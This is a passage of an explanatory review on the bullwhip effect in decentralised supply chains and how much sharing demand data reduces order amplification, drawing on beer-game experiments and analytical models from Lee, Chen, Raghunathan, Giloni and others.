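# Does sharing information make decentralised multi-agent systems more efficient? Evidence from supply chains

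## What goes wrong in a decentralised supply chain, and what could be shared?

A supply chain is the series of firms that a product passes through on its way to consumers, typically a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer. Goods flow downstream, towards the consumer, and orders flow upstream, towards the factory. In a decentralised chain, each firm decides for itself how much to order, based mostly on its own stock and its immediate customer's orders. Such a chain is a small multi-agent system, a set of separate decision-makers whose choices affect one another. Researchers have studied these chains for about seventy years.

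Orders in a decentralised supply chain typically swing more than sales do. In 1956 and 1957, managers at General Electric were puzzled by an appliance factory in Kentucky that would run three shifts, seven days a week, then lay off half its workers two or three years later. They blamed the business cycle. Jay Forrester of MIT worked through the factory's stock, backlog and hiring by hand, week by week, and found that the instability would appear even if customers bought at a constant rate (Martinez-Moyano, 2024, *History of the Beer Game*).

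### The bullwhip effect and its measures

The bullwhip effect got its name from Procter & Gamble. Babies use diapers at a steady rate, and shop sales of Pampers fluctuated only moderately. Distributors' orders fluctuated much more, and Procter & Gamble's own orders to suppliers such as 3M fluctuated more still. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang describe this case in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), an article for managers. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, their more formal paper of the same year, defines the effect as orders to the supplier having a larger variance than sales to the buyer, with the distortion growing upstream.

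The usual measure of the bullwhip effect is the amplification ratio, which is the variance of the orders a stage places divided by the variance of the orders or demand it receives. At a ratio of 1 the two variances are equal, and a ratio above 1 indicates bullwhip. Ratios multiply along the chain, so if three stages each have a ratio of 2, the factory receives orders with eight times the variance of customer demand.

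Order variance can fall without reducing amplification or cost. Suppose the variances of orders at three successive stages fall from 10, 20 and 40 to 5, 10 and 20. Orders are steadier at every stage, but the variance still doubles from each stage to the next. Costs can even rise when a firm smooths its orders. Boute and Lambrecht's *Exploring the bullwhip effect by means of spreadsheet simulation* shows that the firm can end up with larger swings in stock and poorer service, because its stock has to absorb the variation in demand that its orders do not.

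Outside the classroom, the bullwhip effect is common but not universal. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* reports that purchases varied more than sales at about two-thirds of 4,689 public US companies between 1974 and 2008. The mean bullwhip was 15.8% of total demand variability, and the median was 6.7%. In *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, Cachon, Randall and Schmidt used industry-level data and found the effect in wholesaling, but generally not in retailing or most of manufacturing.

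### The beer game

Much of the experimental evidence comes from a classroom exercise that grew out of Forrester's work. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each player decides every week how many cases of beer to order from the next player upstream or, at the factory, how many to brew. In the standard version, an order takes two weeks to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more to arrive, so a player waits at least four weeks for a delivery, and longer if the supplier has run out. The factory waits three weeks for its beer and has unlimited capacity.

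Each week, the player first receives any beer due to arrive, then reads the incoming order and ships what the stock allows. Any shortfall is added to the backlog of unfilled orders, which the player must ship later. After recording the stock or backlog, the player places a new order. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case in backlog costs $1.

Each player starts with 12 cases in stock and 4 cases at each step of the delivery pipeline. Customers buy 4 cases a week until week 5, and 8 a week from then on. The players do not know this in advance. Only the retailer learns what customers buy, and the rules forbid the retailer to tell the others. The other players know their own stock and backlog, and the orders that reach them after a delay from the player they supply.

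Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper that *Management Science* published in revised form in 1989, analysed eleven games with reliable records. Customer orders rose once, from 4 to 8, but factory orders peaked at 32 on average, and their variance was 5.5 times that of retail orders. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, calculated from Sterman's data that the variance grew by a factor of 1.77 from retailer to wholesaler, 1.96 from wholesaler to distributor and 1.60 from distributor to factory. Teams' costs were ten times what a simple ordering rule would have achieved with the same limited information. When asked afterwards to sketch customer orders, most players drew a wave, although the orders had changed only once.

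The board game is a slightly imperfect test of how people behave without information about each other's stock. Sterman notes that players could look along the table and see how much beer the others had. Croson and Donohue used a computerised version that prevents this.

### How an order grows on its way upstream

Inventory theory offers each player a sensible rule, the order-up-to or base-stock policy. The player picks a target and orders enough to bring stock plus supply line (goods ordered but not yet received), less backlog, up to it:

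order = target − (stock + supply line − backlog)

If the target never moves, the player simply reorders whatever the customer has just taken, and no bullwhip arises. If the target does move, the order becomes

order = latest demand + change in target

and the second term does the damage. Suppose every stage sets its target at one week's worth of the latest order it received. To keep the arithmetic short, let orders reach the next stage at once, and rule out negative orders.

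| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 36 | 68 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In week 2 the retailer needs 8 cases to replace what customers took and another 4 to raise its target from 4 to 8, so it orders 12. Demand seems to the wholesaler to have tripled, so it orders 12 cases to replace stock and 8 to raise its own target, for a total of 20. The distributor then orders 20 plus 16, or 36, and the factory brews 36 plus 32, or 68. The factory then stands idle for five weeks, although customers have bought 8 cases every week throughout. With a fixed target, every figure in the week-2 row would have been 8.

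### Causes that need no mistake

No firm in the table forgets anything or miscalculates, and Lee and colleagues argue that in practice, too, the bullwhip effect often arises from firms that each order rationally. Their analysis starts from an idealised chain in which firms don't need to forecast from past demand, supply is unlimited with a fixed delivery time, placing an order costs nothing extra and the price stays constant. In this chain a fixed target is optimal, and orders vary exactly as much as demand. Relaxing the conditions one at a time gives four causes of the bullwhip effect.

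Demand forecasting is the cause at work in the table. Lee and colleagues let demand in each period equal a constant, plus a fraction ρ of the previous period's demand, plus a random shock. When ρ is positive, high sales today do predict high sales tomorrow, and the retailer's cost-minimising order is the latest demand plus *a* times its latest change, where

*a* = ρ(1 − ρ^(L+1)) / (1 − ρ)

and L is the delivery time. The table uses *a* = 1. With ρ = 0.5 and L = 3 the formula gives 0.94, so the retailer's behaviour there is not far-fetched. The amplification ratio in that case works out at 2.8, against 1.75 if delivery is immediate. Since this retailer is minimising its own cost, a ratio above 1 does not show that the stage producing it has blundered. Much of the harm falls on whoever has to fill the orders.

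Firms batch their orders, ordering monthly instead of daily, for example, because handling orders is costly and full truckloads earn discounts. Their combined orders vary much more if they all order at the same time. Suppose eight retailers each sell an average of 4 units a week, with a variance of 4, and order every fourth week. The formulas in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* give their combined weekly orders a variance of 32 if two retailers order each week and 3,104 if all eight order in the same week.

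Rationing distorts orders in a different way. When a product is scarce and the manufacturer fills, for example, only half of every order, buyers who expect this ask for more than they need. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, and the company could not tell how much of the increase was real demand. Many resellers cancelled their orders once the shortage ended, and the excess stock and unnecessary capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

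Price changes cause similar swings in orders without any shortage. Buyers stock up during a promotion, then order nothing until they have run down the extra stock.

Lee and colleagues recommend sharing sales data to reduce forecasting errors, and sharing capacity and supply data to reduce rationing games. For batching and price swings, they mainly propose lower ordering costs, regular delivery appointments and stable prices. A factory with yesterday's exact retail sales data will still receive a month's orders on one day if its customers' planning systems run monthly. The standard beer game leaves out batching, rationing and price changes, so its results apply only to forecasting and the players' own reasoning.

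### Forgetting what is on the way

Sterman attributed over-ordering in the beer game to the players' reasoning. When players see empty shelves, they order again, giving too little weight to the beer already in the supply line. They then have too much stock when all the orders arrive.

To measure this, Sterman fitted an ordering rule to each player's decisions. The rule assumes that a player orders the demand they expect, plus a fraction of the gap between a desired level and what they have. What they have is stock less backlog, plus β times the supply line. A β of 1 means a case on its way counts as much as a case on the shelf, and a β of 0 means the player ignores orders until they arrive. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of the supply line. One factory player with a β of 0 tried to close 65% of the gap every week, ordered as many as 50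 cases, and later held 69 in stock.

Croson and Donohue use a simpler test that makes fewer assumptions about how people forecast. They regress each player's orders on stock, supply line, orders received, shipments received and time. Under an order-up-to policy, one extra case should reduce the next order by one case, whether it is in stock or in the supply line, so both weights should be −1. Players underweight the supply line if its weight is closer to zero than the weight on stock. Sterman's players averaged −0.26 for stock and −0.09 for the supply line, so they responded weakly to both, but much more weakly to beer that had not yet arrived.

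Lee and colleagues accept that players neglect the supply line, but they point out that players also don't know what customers will buy, so they have good reason to treat a large order as information about demand. Telling everyone about demand should reduce the swings if ignorance of demand causes them, but it may do little if the cause is players losing track of their own orders. Croson and Donohue therefore told every player in their experiments the distribution of customer demand.

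### What could be shared, and by whom

"Information sharing" covers several different flows, which need not have the same effect.

| Information | Sender | Receiver | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final demand | Retailer | All stages upstream | Forecast from purchases instead of from orders |
| Stock and backlog | Any stage | Any other stage | Anticipate a customer's order or a supplier's shortage |
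| Capacity and production plans | Factory | Stages downstream | Avoid over-ordering against an imagined shortage |
| Forecasts and planned orders | Buyer | Supplier | Prepare before the order arrives |
| Ordering rules | Any stage | Its trading partners | Predict how a partner will react |

Demand sharing means giving upstream stages data on customers' purchases, and inventory sharing means giving stages data on one another's stock and backlog. A partner can in principle audit both kinds of data, because they are records. A forecast is a prediction, and a buyer who fears a shortage has a motive to inflate it. Some contracts deal with this by making the forecast gradually binding. Lee and colleagues describe one in which the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and must then order the final figure.

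Ordering rules receive less attention than sales figures, though firms with the same data can make different decisions. Lee and colleagues warn that firms with the same demand data will still create swings in orders if they forecast differently. Their more drastic remedy is to let one member of the chain forecast and order for the others, as Procter & Gamble did for Wal-Mart's diapers. This goes well beyond sharing information, because the other members no longer make their own ordering decisions.

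### Whose costs count

Agents in a decentralised supply chain can share a goal. In the beer game, each team tries to minimise its total cost. Sterman's players each staked $1, and the team with the lowest total won the pot. Croson and Donohue paid each player $5 plus a bonus of up to $20 that depended on how the team's total compared with those of other teams. In Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues' *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), language models play the four roles and also share the goal of minimising total cost.

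A self-interested agent, by contrast, minimises its own cost or maximises its own profit. In the game, a wholesaler who runs out pays $1 a week for each case owed to the retailer, and the retailer, left short, may be paying another $1 for a case owed to a customer. Under team pay the wholesaler has reason to care about both charges, but under individual pay only about the first. In Lee and colleagues' rationing model, the retailers are also self-interested. Each minimises its own expected cost given what the others order, and all of them order more than they would if supply were unlimited.

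Many experiments described as tests of decentralised agents pay players according to their team's result. When such a chain performs badly, selfish incentives are a poor explanation. Better ones are ignorance, faulty reasoning, doubt about the other players, and the habit of managing one's own position and losing sight of the whole, which Peter Senge of MIT observed in beer-game players. When shared data help such a chain, the result shows the value of information to agents who already want the same thing. These experiments cannot show whether a firm paid on its own profit would share its data or report them truthfully.

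## How much amplification does shared demand data remove when everyone orders by rule?

Sharing demand data would have cut the factory's peak output from 68 cases to 24 in the four-stage example above, where customers' purchases rose from 4 cases to 8. Suppose each stage still sets its target at one week's demand, but bases it on what customers bought instead of the order it received. In week 2 every stage raises its target by 4, so the retailer orders 12, the wholesaler 16 and the distributor 20, and the factory brews 24. From week 3 onwards everyone orders 8, and the factory never stands idle. The factory's output still rises by 20 cases in response to an increase of 4 in customers' purchases.

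### One retailer with a moving average

The standard calculation comes from *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000), by Chen, Drezner and colleagues. *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by the same team, sets out the model and its assumptions. In the simplest case, customer demand in each period is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. The retailer doesn't know the mean of that distribution, so it averages demand over the last *p* periods and orders enough to bring stock plus supply line up to *L* times that average, where *L* is the delivery time plus one period. The retailer adds safety stock by increasing *L*. For example, a retailer that waits three weeks for goods might hold four weeks' worth of forecast demand.

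Each period the average takes in the newest demand and drops the one from *p* periods earlier. The target therefore moves by *L*/*p* times the difference between them, and the retailer orders

order = latest demand + (*L*/*p*) × (latest demand − demand *p* periods earlier)

The two demands are independent, so the amplification ratio is

(1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

With *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, the retailer orders 1.4 times the latest demand minus 0.4 times the demand of five periods ago, so the ratio is 1.96 + 0.16 = 2.12. The retailer more than doubles the variance even though average demand has not changed and every forecast revision is a response to random variation.

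The formula is exact for this retailer and a lower bound for one that also keeps re-estimating how variable demand is to adjust its safety stock. Simchi-Levi's *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* finds that, for normally distributed demand, this re-estimation adds at least *z*²*L*/*p*² to the ratio, where *z* is the safety factor. At *z* = 2, that is at least another 0.32. The ordering rule sometimes produces a negative order, which the model treats as a return of surplus goods free of charge. This is unrealistic, but Chen and colleagues report simulations in which it made little difference.

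Positive correlation between successive demands reduces the amplification. If the correlation is ρ, the part of the formula after the 1 is multiplied by 1 − ρ^*p*. At ρ = 0.9 the ratio falls from 2.12 to 1.46, because the newest and oldest demands in the average tend to be alike. In Lee and colleagues' model, uncorrelated demand produces no bullwhip, because the retailer knows how demand behaves and doesn't revise its forecast when past demand doesn't help predict future demand. The retailer here still updates its average in that case.

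### Four stages, with and without shared demand

A wholesaler, a distributor and a factory now follow the same rule with the same *L* and *p*. Without demand sharing, each averages the orders it receives. With it, each uses the retailer's average of customer demand but must still fill the orders it receives. The table gives the variance of each stage's orders as a multiple of the variance of customer demand.

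| Stage | Without sharing, lower bound | Without sharing, exact | With sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 4.49 | 5.12 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | 9.53 | 13.5 | 6.28 |
| Factory | 20.2 | 37.7 | 9.32 |

Chen and colleagues obtain the lower bound by applying the one-stage formula at each stage and multiplying the results. The bound is too low because the retailer's orders, unlike customer demand, are not independent over time. A period of high demand raises the retailer's average for five periods and then drops out of it, so an unusually large order tends to be followed five periods later by an unusually small one. The wholesaler's rule responds to the difference between those two orders. *The impact of information enrichment on the Bullwhip effect in supply chains* (Dejonckheere, Disney and colleagues, 2004) measured the shortfall in a chain with a 19-period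 average, where the bound was 7.7 at the fourth stage and the true figure was 11.4.

For *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, substituting each stage's rule into the next gives the factory's orders without sharing as

3.84 D₀ − 4.39 D₅ + 1.88 D₁₀ − 0.36 D₁₅ + 0.03 D₂₀

where D₀ is the latest customer demand and D₅ the demand of five periods ago. The factory is still reacting to sales from twenty periods back, and more strongly to those from five periods back than to the latest. With sharing its orders are simply 2.6 D₀ − 1.6 D₅.

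That second expression shows why the lead times add up under sharing. Each stage passes on the order it received and adds its own adjustment, *L*/*p* times the same difference in customer demand. Four stages add four such adjustments, so the one-stage formula applies with the summed lead time, here 8, in place of *L*:

1 + 2(8)/5 + 2(8²)/5² = 9.32

Sharing therefore removes about three-quarters of the variance at the factory and none at the retailer, which already had the data. The bullwhip effect remains, although the factory's own amplification ratio, measured against the distributor's orders, falls from 2.8 to 1.5. Every stage still revises its estimate of demand each period and has to cover a delay, so it changes its target and sends that change upstream on top of the other stages' changes. Coordinating stock, by having each stage set its target for all the stock from its own warehouse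 down to the shops, leaves the variances unchanged.

The benefit of sharing also depends on what the upstream firms would have done without the data. In this model they treat incoming orders as raw demand, but a shrewder supplier might infer customer demand from them.

### Slower forecasts and faster deliveries

The variances depend only on the ratio of *L* to *p*, so averaging over ten periods instead of five has the same effect as halving *L*. Either change reduces the retailer's variance ratio from 2.12 to 1.48. At the factory, it reduces the variance from 37.7 to 6.3 without sharing, and from 9.3 to 3.9 with sharing. Factory orders are therefore steadier in a chain that averages over ten periods without sharing than in one that averages over five with sharing.

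Longer delays make sharing more valuable. If *L* doubles to 4 while the firms still average over five periods, the factory's variance is 627 times that of customer demand without sharing and 28 times with sharing.

Averaging over more weeks appears to help without any drawback here only because average demand never changes. If average sales rose from 4 to 8 a week, a firm's twenty-week average would take ten weeks to reach 6, and the firm would run short of stock in the meantime.

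### When everyone already knows the distribution

As *p* grows, the ratio approaches 1, because the estimate and the target change less from period to period. For a firm that knows the distribution of demand from the start, the ratio is already 1. Fangruo Chen's *Information Sharing and Supply Chain Coordination* (2001) describes a chain with stable, known demand and fixed delays, whose managers all want to minimise total cost. The best policy is for each manager to keep a constant target, so the factory receives customer demand unchanged except for the delay.

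Croson and Donohue note that this holds whether stages see only their own stock or the whole chain's. Theory therefore predicts no bullwhip in such a chain, with or without sharing, though participants in their experiments did not behave that way. Knowing that demand is stable steadies the orders, and a live feed of sales data does not provide that knowledge. A firm that receives the feed but keeps recalculating its average demand will still amplify orders.

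### Other ordering rules

Dejonckheere and colleagues repeated the comparison for several ordering rules, using control engineering methods that treat a chain as a series of filters acting on a signal. They checked the results by simulating 10,000 periods of random demand. Each delivery took three periods in the examples that used a demand average. The figures are again multiples of the variance of customer demand.

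| Ordering rule | Retailer | Factory, without sharing | Factory, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to, 19-period moving average | 1.67 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Order-up-to, exponential smoothing | 2.26 | 27.2 | 9.2 |
| Order-up-to, target follows the latest change in demand | 2.92 | 172 | 17.3 |
| Smoothing rule | 0.42 | 1.38 | 0.43 |

Exponential smoothing moves the forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest demand, here a tenth. It gives recent sales more weight than a moving average does, so orders vary more. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds even when the two methods are equally accurate. They also find that retailers who allow for a trend in demand amplify variability more than those who don't, even if there is no trend, because they have one more quantity to estimate.

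The third rule in the table is a milder version of the rule in the four-stage example, moving targets by 0.6 of the latest change in demand. It produces by far the largest swings, and sharing demand data cuts them to a tenth.

An order-up-to policy closes the whole gap between target and actual stock at once. Under the smoothing rule, each stage instead orders its forecast plus a quarter of that gap and a quarter of the gap in the supply line. Wang and Disney (2015) note in their review of the field, *The bullwhip effect*, that rules of this family are mathematically equivalent to the one Sterman fitted to his beer-game players. But the players gave the supply line too little weight, while this rule gives it the same weight as stock.

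Changing the ordering rule reduces the variance of the factory's orders more than sharing the data does. Without sharing, the smoothing rule leaves that variance at 1.38, well below the 5.3 of the best order-up-to chain with sharing. The retailer's orders under this rule have less than half the variance of demand, but the variance rises upstream, and by the fourth stage orders vary more than customer demand. With sharing, the variance stays between 0.41 and 0.43 at every stage. Dejonckheere and colleagues looked only at orders, though, and a firm that smooths its orders may have to hold more stock.

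### Unreliable deliveries

These calculations all assume that goods arrive after a fixed delay. Chatfield and colleagues, in *The bullwhip effect* (2004), simulated a four-stage chain with an order-up-to policy and found that random delivery times make amplification worse. When their simulation used the assumptions of the two earlier models, sharing cut amplification at the factory by nearly 50%, close to the 53% in the moving-average row above. Kim, Chatfield and colleagues extended the formulas to random delays in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a supply chain with stochastic lead time*. According to Wang and Disney, variance under random delays can still grow exponentially up the chain without sharing, but only linearly with it.

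Firms may also have to forecast delivery times. *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (Michna, Disney and Nielsen, 2019) analyses firms that use moving averages to forecast both demand and delivery times. Suppose a firm sells exactly 4 cases a week and sets its target at expected weekly sales times the expected wait. If late deliveries lead it to expect a wait of three weeks instead of two, it raises its target by 4 cases and its next order doubles from 4 cases to 8. Sales data cannot prevent this, because the firm's sales forecast was already correct. Large orders can also overload a supplier and lengthen the delays, and Wang and Disney cite two studies in which ignoring this feedback led to an underestimate of the bullwhip effect.

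### When a high ratio matters

Variance adds to costs only when each extra unit of output costs more than the last, or when changing the level of output is expensive, as at General Electric's appliance factory. Wang and Disney list other expenses, including overtime, idle machines and extra set-ups. A supplier that can vary its output cheaply has much less to gain from steady orders.

Fangruo Chen calls the bullwhip effect "a symptom, not a problem", and warns against making its removal a goal. In a model he developed with Rungson Samroengraja, one supplier with limited capacity serves several identical retailers, who pay a fixed charge for each delivery. The supplier sees smoother demand if the retailers take turns ordering on a fixed schedule, but the total cost is often lower if each retailer orders a fixed quantity whenever its stock runs low. Chen also imagines a manufacturer that sees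 shop sales and decides for itself when to ship. The retailer's orders could then swing wildly without harm, because they would exist mainly for accounting.

Large swings in orders can also be the right response to demand. In a model by Stephen Graves that Chen reviews, part of every surprise in sales is permanent. Suppose a retailer sells 10 cases more than it forecast, knows that half the increase will last, and waits two weeks for deliveries. It should order 10 extra cases to replace what it sold, plus 5 for each of the two weeks, or 20 in all. If it held its orders steady for the supplier's sake, it would run short whenever sales rose permanently. The variance of its orders around the forecast is therefore four times that of demand, and the stages above amplify the swings further. Croson and Donohue observe that the amplification in this model does not seem to depend on how much information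 the upstream stages have.

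## What does demand data tell a supplier that orders do not?

A supplier that sees only orders may still know a good deal about demand. If it knows the retailer's ordering rule, it can try to work backwards from the orders to the sales. If it succeeds, sales data will not improve its forecasts. Researchers have argued since 2000 about when a supplier can infer sales from orders.

### A gain that order history can replace

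Lee, So and Tang (2000) modelled one retailer and one manufacturer in *The Value of Information Sharing in a Two-Level Supply Chain*. Customer demand follows the pattern described earlier, a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), in which each period's demand is a constant plus a fraction ρ of the previous period's demand and a random shock. Both firms know the constant, ρ and the variance of the shocks, but only the retailer sees sales. The retailer again orders the latest demand plus *a* times the latest change in demand, where *a* depends on ρ and the delivery time.

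The manufacturer has to forecast the orders that will arrive while it waits for its own supplies. Its safety stock, the extra stock it holds in case the forecast is wrong, is proportional to the standard deviation of the forecast error. Lee, So and Tang assume that a manufacturer without shared demand data forecasts from the latest order alone, but different sales histories can produce the same order. With *a* = 0.75, an order of 135 could come from a retailer whose sales have been steady at 135, or from one whose sales have just risen from 100 to 120.

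Sales data remove the ambiguity, which can make the manufacturer's forecasts much more accurate. In one of Lee, So and Tang's examples, the retailer waits ten periods for its goods and the manufacturer waits five. Their formulas imply that sharing sales data reduces the standard deviation of the manufacturer's forecast error by 7% at ρ = 0.5 and by 45% at ρ = 0.9. Real products can have values of ρ nearly that high. Lee, So and Tang found values from 0.26 to 0.89 in the weekly sales of 165 supermarket products, according to *Reduction of the value of information sharing as demand becomes strongly auto-correlated* (Babai, Boylan and colleagues, 2016).

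The reply came a year later. Raghunathan (2001), in *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain*, pointed out that the manufacturer has every past order on file, not only the latest. It also knows the retailer's rule, which it can rearrange:

latest demand = (order + *a* × previous demand) / (1 + *a*)

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the delivery time is one period, so *a* is 0.75. Sales rise from 100 to 120, and the retailer orders 135. If the manufacturer knows that earlier sales were 100, it can calculate the new sales exactly, since (135 + 75) / 1.75 = 120. If it wrongly believes they were 107, it gets 123, so its error falls from 7 to 3. Each further order multiplies the error by the same factor, *a*/(1 + *a*), or about 0.43. After five periods, about 1.4% of the original error is left, or a tenth of a unit. The manufacturer then knows the retailer's sales almost as well as if the retailer had sent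 them, and Raghunathan concluded that the gain from sharing is insignificant.

The inference is slowest where Lee, So and Tang's gain is largest. At ρ = 0.9 and a delivery time of ten periods, *a* is about 6.2 and the error shrinks by only 14% a period, so it takes 28 periods, rather than five, to fall to 1.4%. With weekly orders, that is more than half a year. This is no obstacle for long-standing partners with stable demand, but it is a serious one for a new product.

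Babai and colleagues report a more practical objection from Ali and Boylan. Raghunathan assumes that the manufacturer knows the constant and ρ for every product but not the sales, yet a retailer would need the same computer systems to send either. Babai and colleagues know of no published case of a firm that receives the parameters and infers the demand. However, a manufacturer that only wants to forecast orders can do without the parameters. When demand is AR(1), the orders follow their own stable statistical pattern, which the manufacturer can estimate from a long enough run of orders.

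Babai and colleagues also dispute Lee, So and Tang's claim that the gain always rises with ρ. They measure the gain as the percentage cut in the manufacturer's average stock. When both delivery times are one period, it peaks at ρ = 0.82 and then falls towards zero. The fall is mostly due to the example, which fixes the constant in the demand equation at 100. Average demand therefore rises from 200 at ρ = 0.5 to 10,000 at ρ = 0.99, and ordinary working stock becomes much larger than safety stock. The percentage cut in safety stock keeps growing with ρ.

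### Orders that a supplier cannot undo

Raghunathan's argument requires the error in the manufacturer's estimate of past sales to shrink, and it always does when ρ is positive. But if ρ is −0.6, a high week tends to precede a low one. If goods also arrive in time for the next week's sales, *a* equals ρ, and the retailer orders 0.4 times the latest demand plus 0.6 times the previous demand. The factor *a*/(1 + *a*) is then −1.5. The error is multiplied by this factor each time the manufacturer infers sales from another order, so an error of 2 becomes −3, then 4.5, then −6.75.

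Statisticians call a series of orders invertible if someone who sees only the orders, past and present, can recover the demand shocks behind them. *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain Under ARMA Demand* (Gaur, Giloni and Seshadri, 2005) applied this idea to autoregressive moving average (ARMA) demand, a broader family of patterns in which demand depends directly on past shocks as well as on past demand. The paper showed that the manufacturer can infer sales from orders under some of these patterns, but benefits from the retailer sharing sales data under the others, where orders are not invertible. In the simplest ARMA case, with one past demand and one past shock, inferring or sharing sales reduced the manufacturer's safety stock by 16.0%, averaged across patterns of both kinds.

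For a remaining group of patterns, Gaur and colleagues concluded that sales data would increase the safety stock, and that the manufacturer should use only the most recent orders. This is odd, because a manufacturer that forecasts as well as possible can ignore data that do not help. *Forecasting and Information Sharing in Supply Chains Under Quasi-ARMA Demand* (Giloni, Hurvich and Seshadri, 2009) showed that Gaur and colleagues' forecasts were not the best available when orders are not invertible. It also corrected an author who had made the opposite mistake of assuming that suppliers can always recover the shocks.

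Their example with ρ = −0.6 shows how much a manufacturer gains from using all past orders and how much more it gains from seeing sales. The manufacturer's mean squared forecast error, in units of the variance of the demand shocks, is 0.52 if it uses only the latest order and 0.36 if it makes the best use of all past orders. Their formulas give 0.16 if it also sees sales. Order history therefore improves the forecast even when it does not reveal demand, but sharing sales data removes more than half of the remaining error.

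With this delivery time, a quarter of the simplest ARMA patterns produce orders that are not invertible, and all of these patterns have a negative coefficient on past demand. AR(1) demand produces such orders when ρ is below −0.5. None of the supermarket products in Lee, So and Tang's sample has a ρ near −0.5, so Raghunathan's reply holds for them as long as AR(1) describes their sales properly.

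The gain can also be unlimited. In some ARMA patterns, a surprise in sales this week implies an equal and opposite change in expected sales next week, and the retailer's order does not respond until a week later. A manufacturer that sees sales then knows the next order exactly, whereas without sales data it learns of each surprise a week too late.

In longer chains it also matters which figures a firm passes on. Giloni and colleagues give an example with a retailer, a supplier that knows the retail sales, and a third firm that serves the supplier. If the supplier passes on only the orders it has received, the third firm's mean squared forecast error stays at 0.38, the same as if it had received nothing. If the supplier passes on the underlying retail shocks, the error falls to 0.013. Kovtun, Giloni and Hurvich (2012), in *Assessing the Difference Between Shock Sharing and Demand Sharing in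 Supply Chains*, found intermediate cases, where a firm's own incoming orders help the next firm somewhat, but less than the shocks do. Sending the original sales data all the way up the chain is safer than having each firm report what its own customer ordered.

### Designing orders to be predictable

In the models so far, the retailer orders in its own interest and the supplier infers what it can from those orders. Caldentey, Giloni and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design and Sharing in Supply Chains*, instead ask how the retailer should order to minimise the two firms' combined costs. In their model, demand in each period is an independent draw from a known normal distribution. The retailer's cost is proportional to the standard deviation of its stock, and the supplier's to the standard deviation of its error in forecasting the next order.

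The table shows results for four ordering rules in this model, for firms whose costs carry equal weight. Order variance is measured in units of the variance of demand, and everything else in units of its standard deviation.

| Retailer's rule | Order variance | Retailer's cost | Supplier's cost, orders only | Supplier's cost, with sales data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder this period's demand at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
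| Order half now and half next period | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Order a quarter now, half next period, a quarter after that | 0.38 | 1.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reorder last period's demand | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Whether a retailer reorders at once or a period late, its orders have the same variance as demand, so the amplification ratio is 1. But the two rules differ greatly for a supplier with sales data, because if the retailer reorders a period late, the supplier already knows the next order and has no forecast error. Caldentey, Giloni and colleagues (2026), in *Binomial Smoothing for Inventory and Information Control in Supply Chains*, conclude that the supplier's costs depend on the part of the orders it cannot predict, and that order variance, the traditional measure, can be misleading.

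The rule that spreads each order over three periods is an example of the binomial smoothing in that paper's title. It cuts the combined cost from 2.00 to 1.52, or by about a quarter, without sharing data. The lowest possible total is 1.51 without sharing and 1.41 with it, so sharing saves only about 6% once the retailer orders as well as it can.

Talwai, Caldentey and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Information Delays in Supply Chains*, find that sharing sales data has value in their model if and only if the supplier could not work out demand from orders alone under the ordering rule that is best with full sharing. If the retailer's costs carry at least √5 (about 2.24) times the weight of the supplier's, the best rule bases at least half of each order on the newest demand, and the supplier can work out demand from the orders. Below that threshold, the retailer should delay more of its response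 to new demand, and the supplier needs sales data to work out demand. As the weight on the supplier's costs grows relative to the retailer's, the ratio of costs without sharing to costs with sharing grows without limit.

The smoother rules require a patient retailer, whose own cost rises from 1.00 to 1.27 in the example. They also require a supplier with a long record of past orders. Talwai and colleagues find that a more elaborate ordering rule can make matters worse if the supplier uses only a short history.

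A retailer could also share its order plans. According to the binomial smoothing paper, Chen and Lee showed in 2009 that a supplier can get much of the value of demand data from projected future orders, without knowing how demand behaves or how the retailer decides what to order. The supplier's costs then depend on how much the retailer revises its plans.

### Planners who depart from the rule

These models all assume that the retailer follows its rule exactly. Cui, Allon and colleagues (2015), in *Information Sharing in Supply Chains*, had the data to check this assumption. A large American maker of drinks and snacks wanted to know how much its customers' sales data would improve its forecasts, so it gave them 126 weeks of records from 2009 to 2011 for one major retail customer. The records cover what the retailer's warehouses sent to its shops, which Cui and colleagues treat as demand,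 and what the warehouses ordered from the manufacturer.

The study concentrated on 14 orange juice and sports drink products with few price promotions, because promotions complicate the retailer's ordering rule. Orders for all 14 show the bullwhip effect, with a variance between 2.4 and 4.4 times that of sales. Cachon, Randall and Schmidt found no general amplification in retailing, but their figures cover whole industries, where a surge in orders for one product can offset a lull in another. Both findings may therefore be right.

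For each of the last 26 weeks, Cui and colleagues made two forecasts of the next order, using only earlier data. The first used a time-series model of past orders, as the company already did. For the second, they estimated the retailer's ordering rule from its sales, stock and orders, then applied that rule to a forecast of the coming week's sales.

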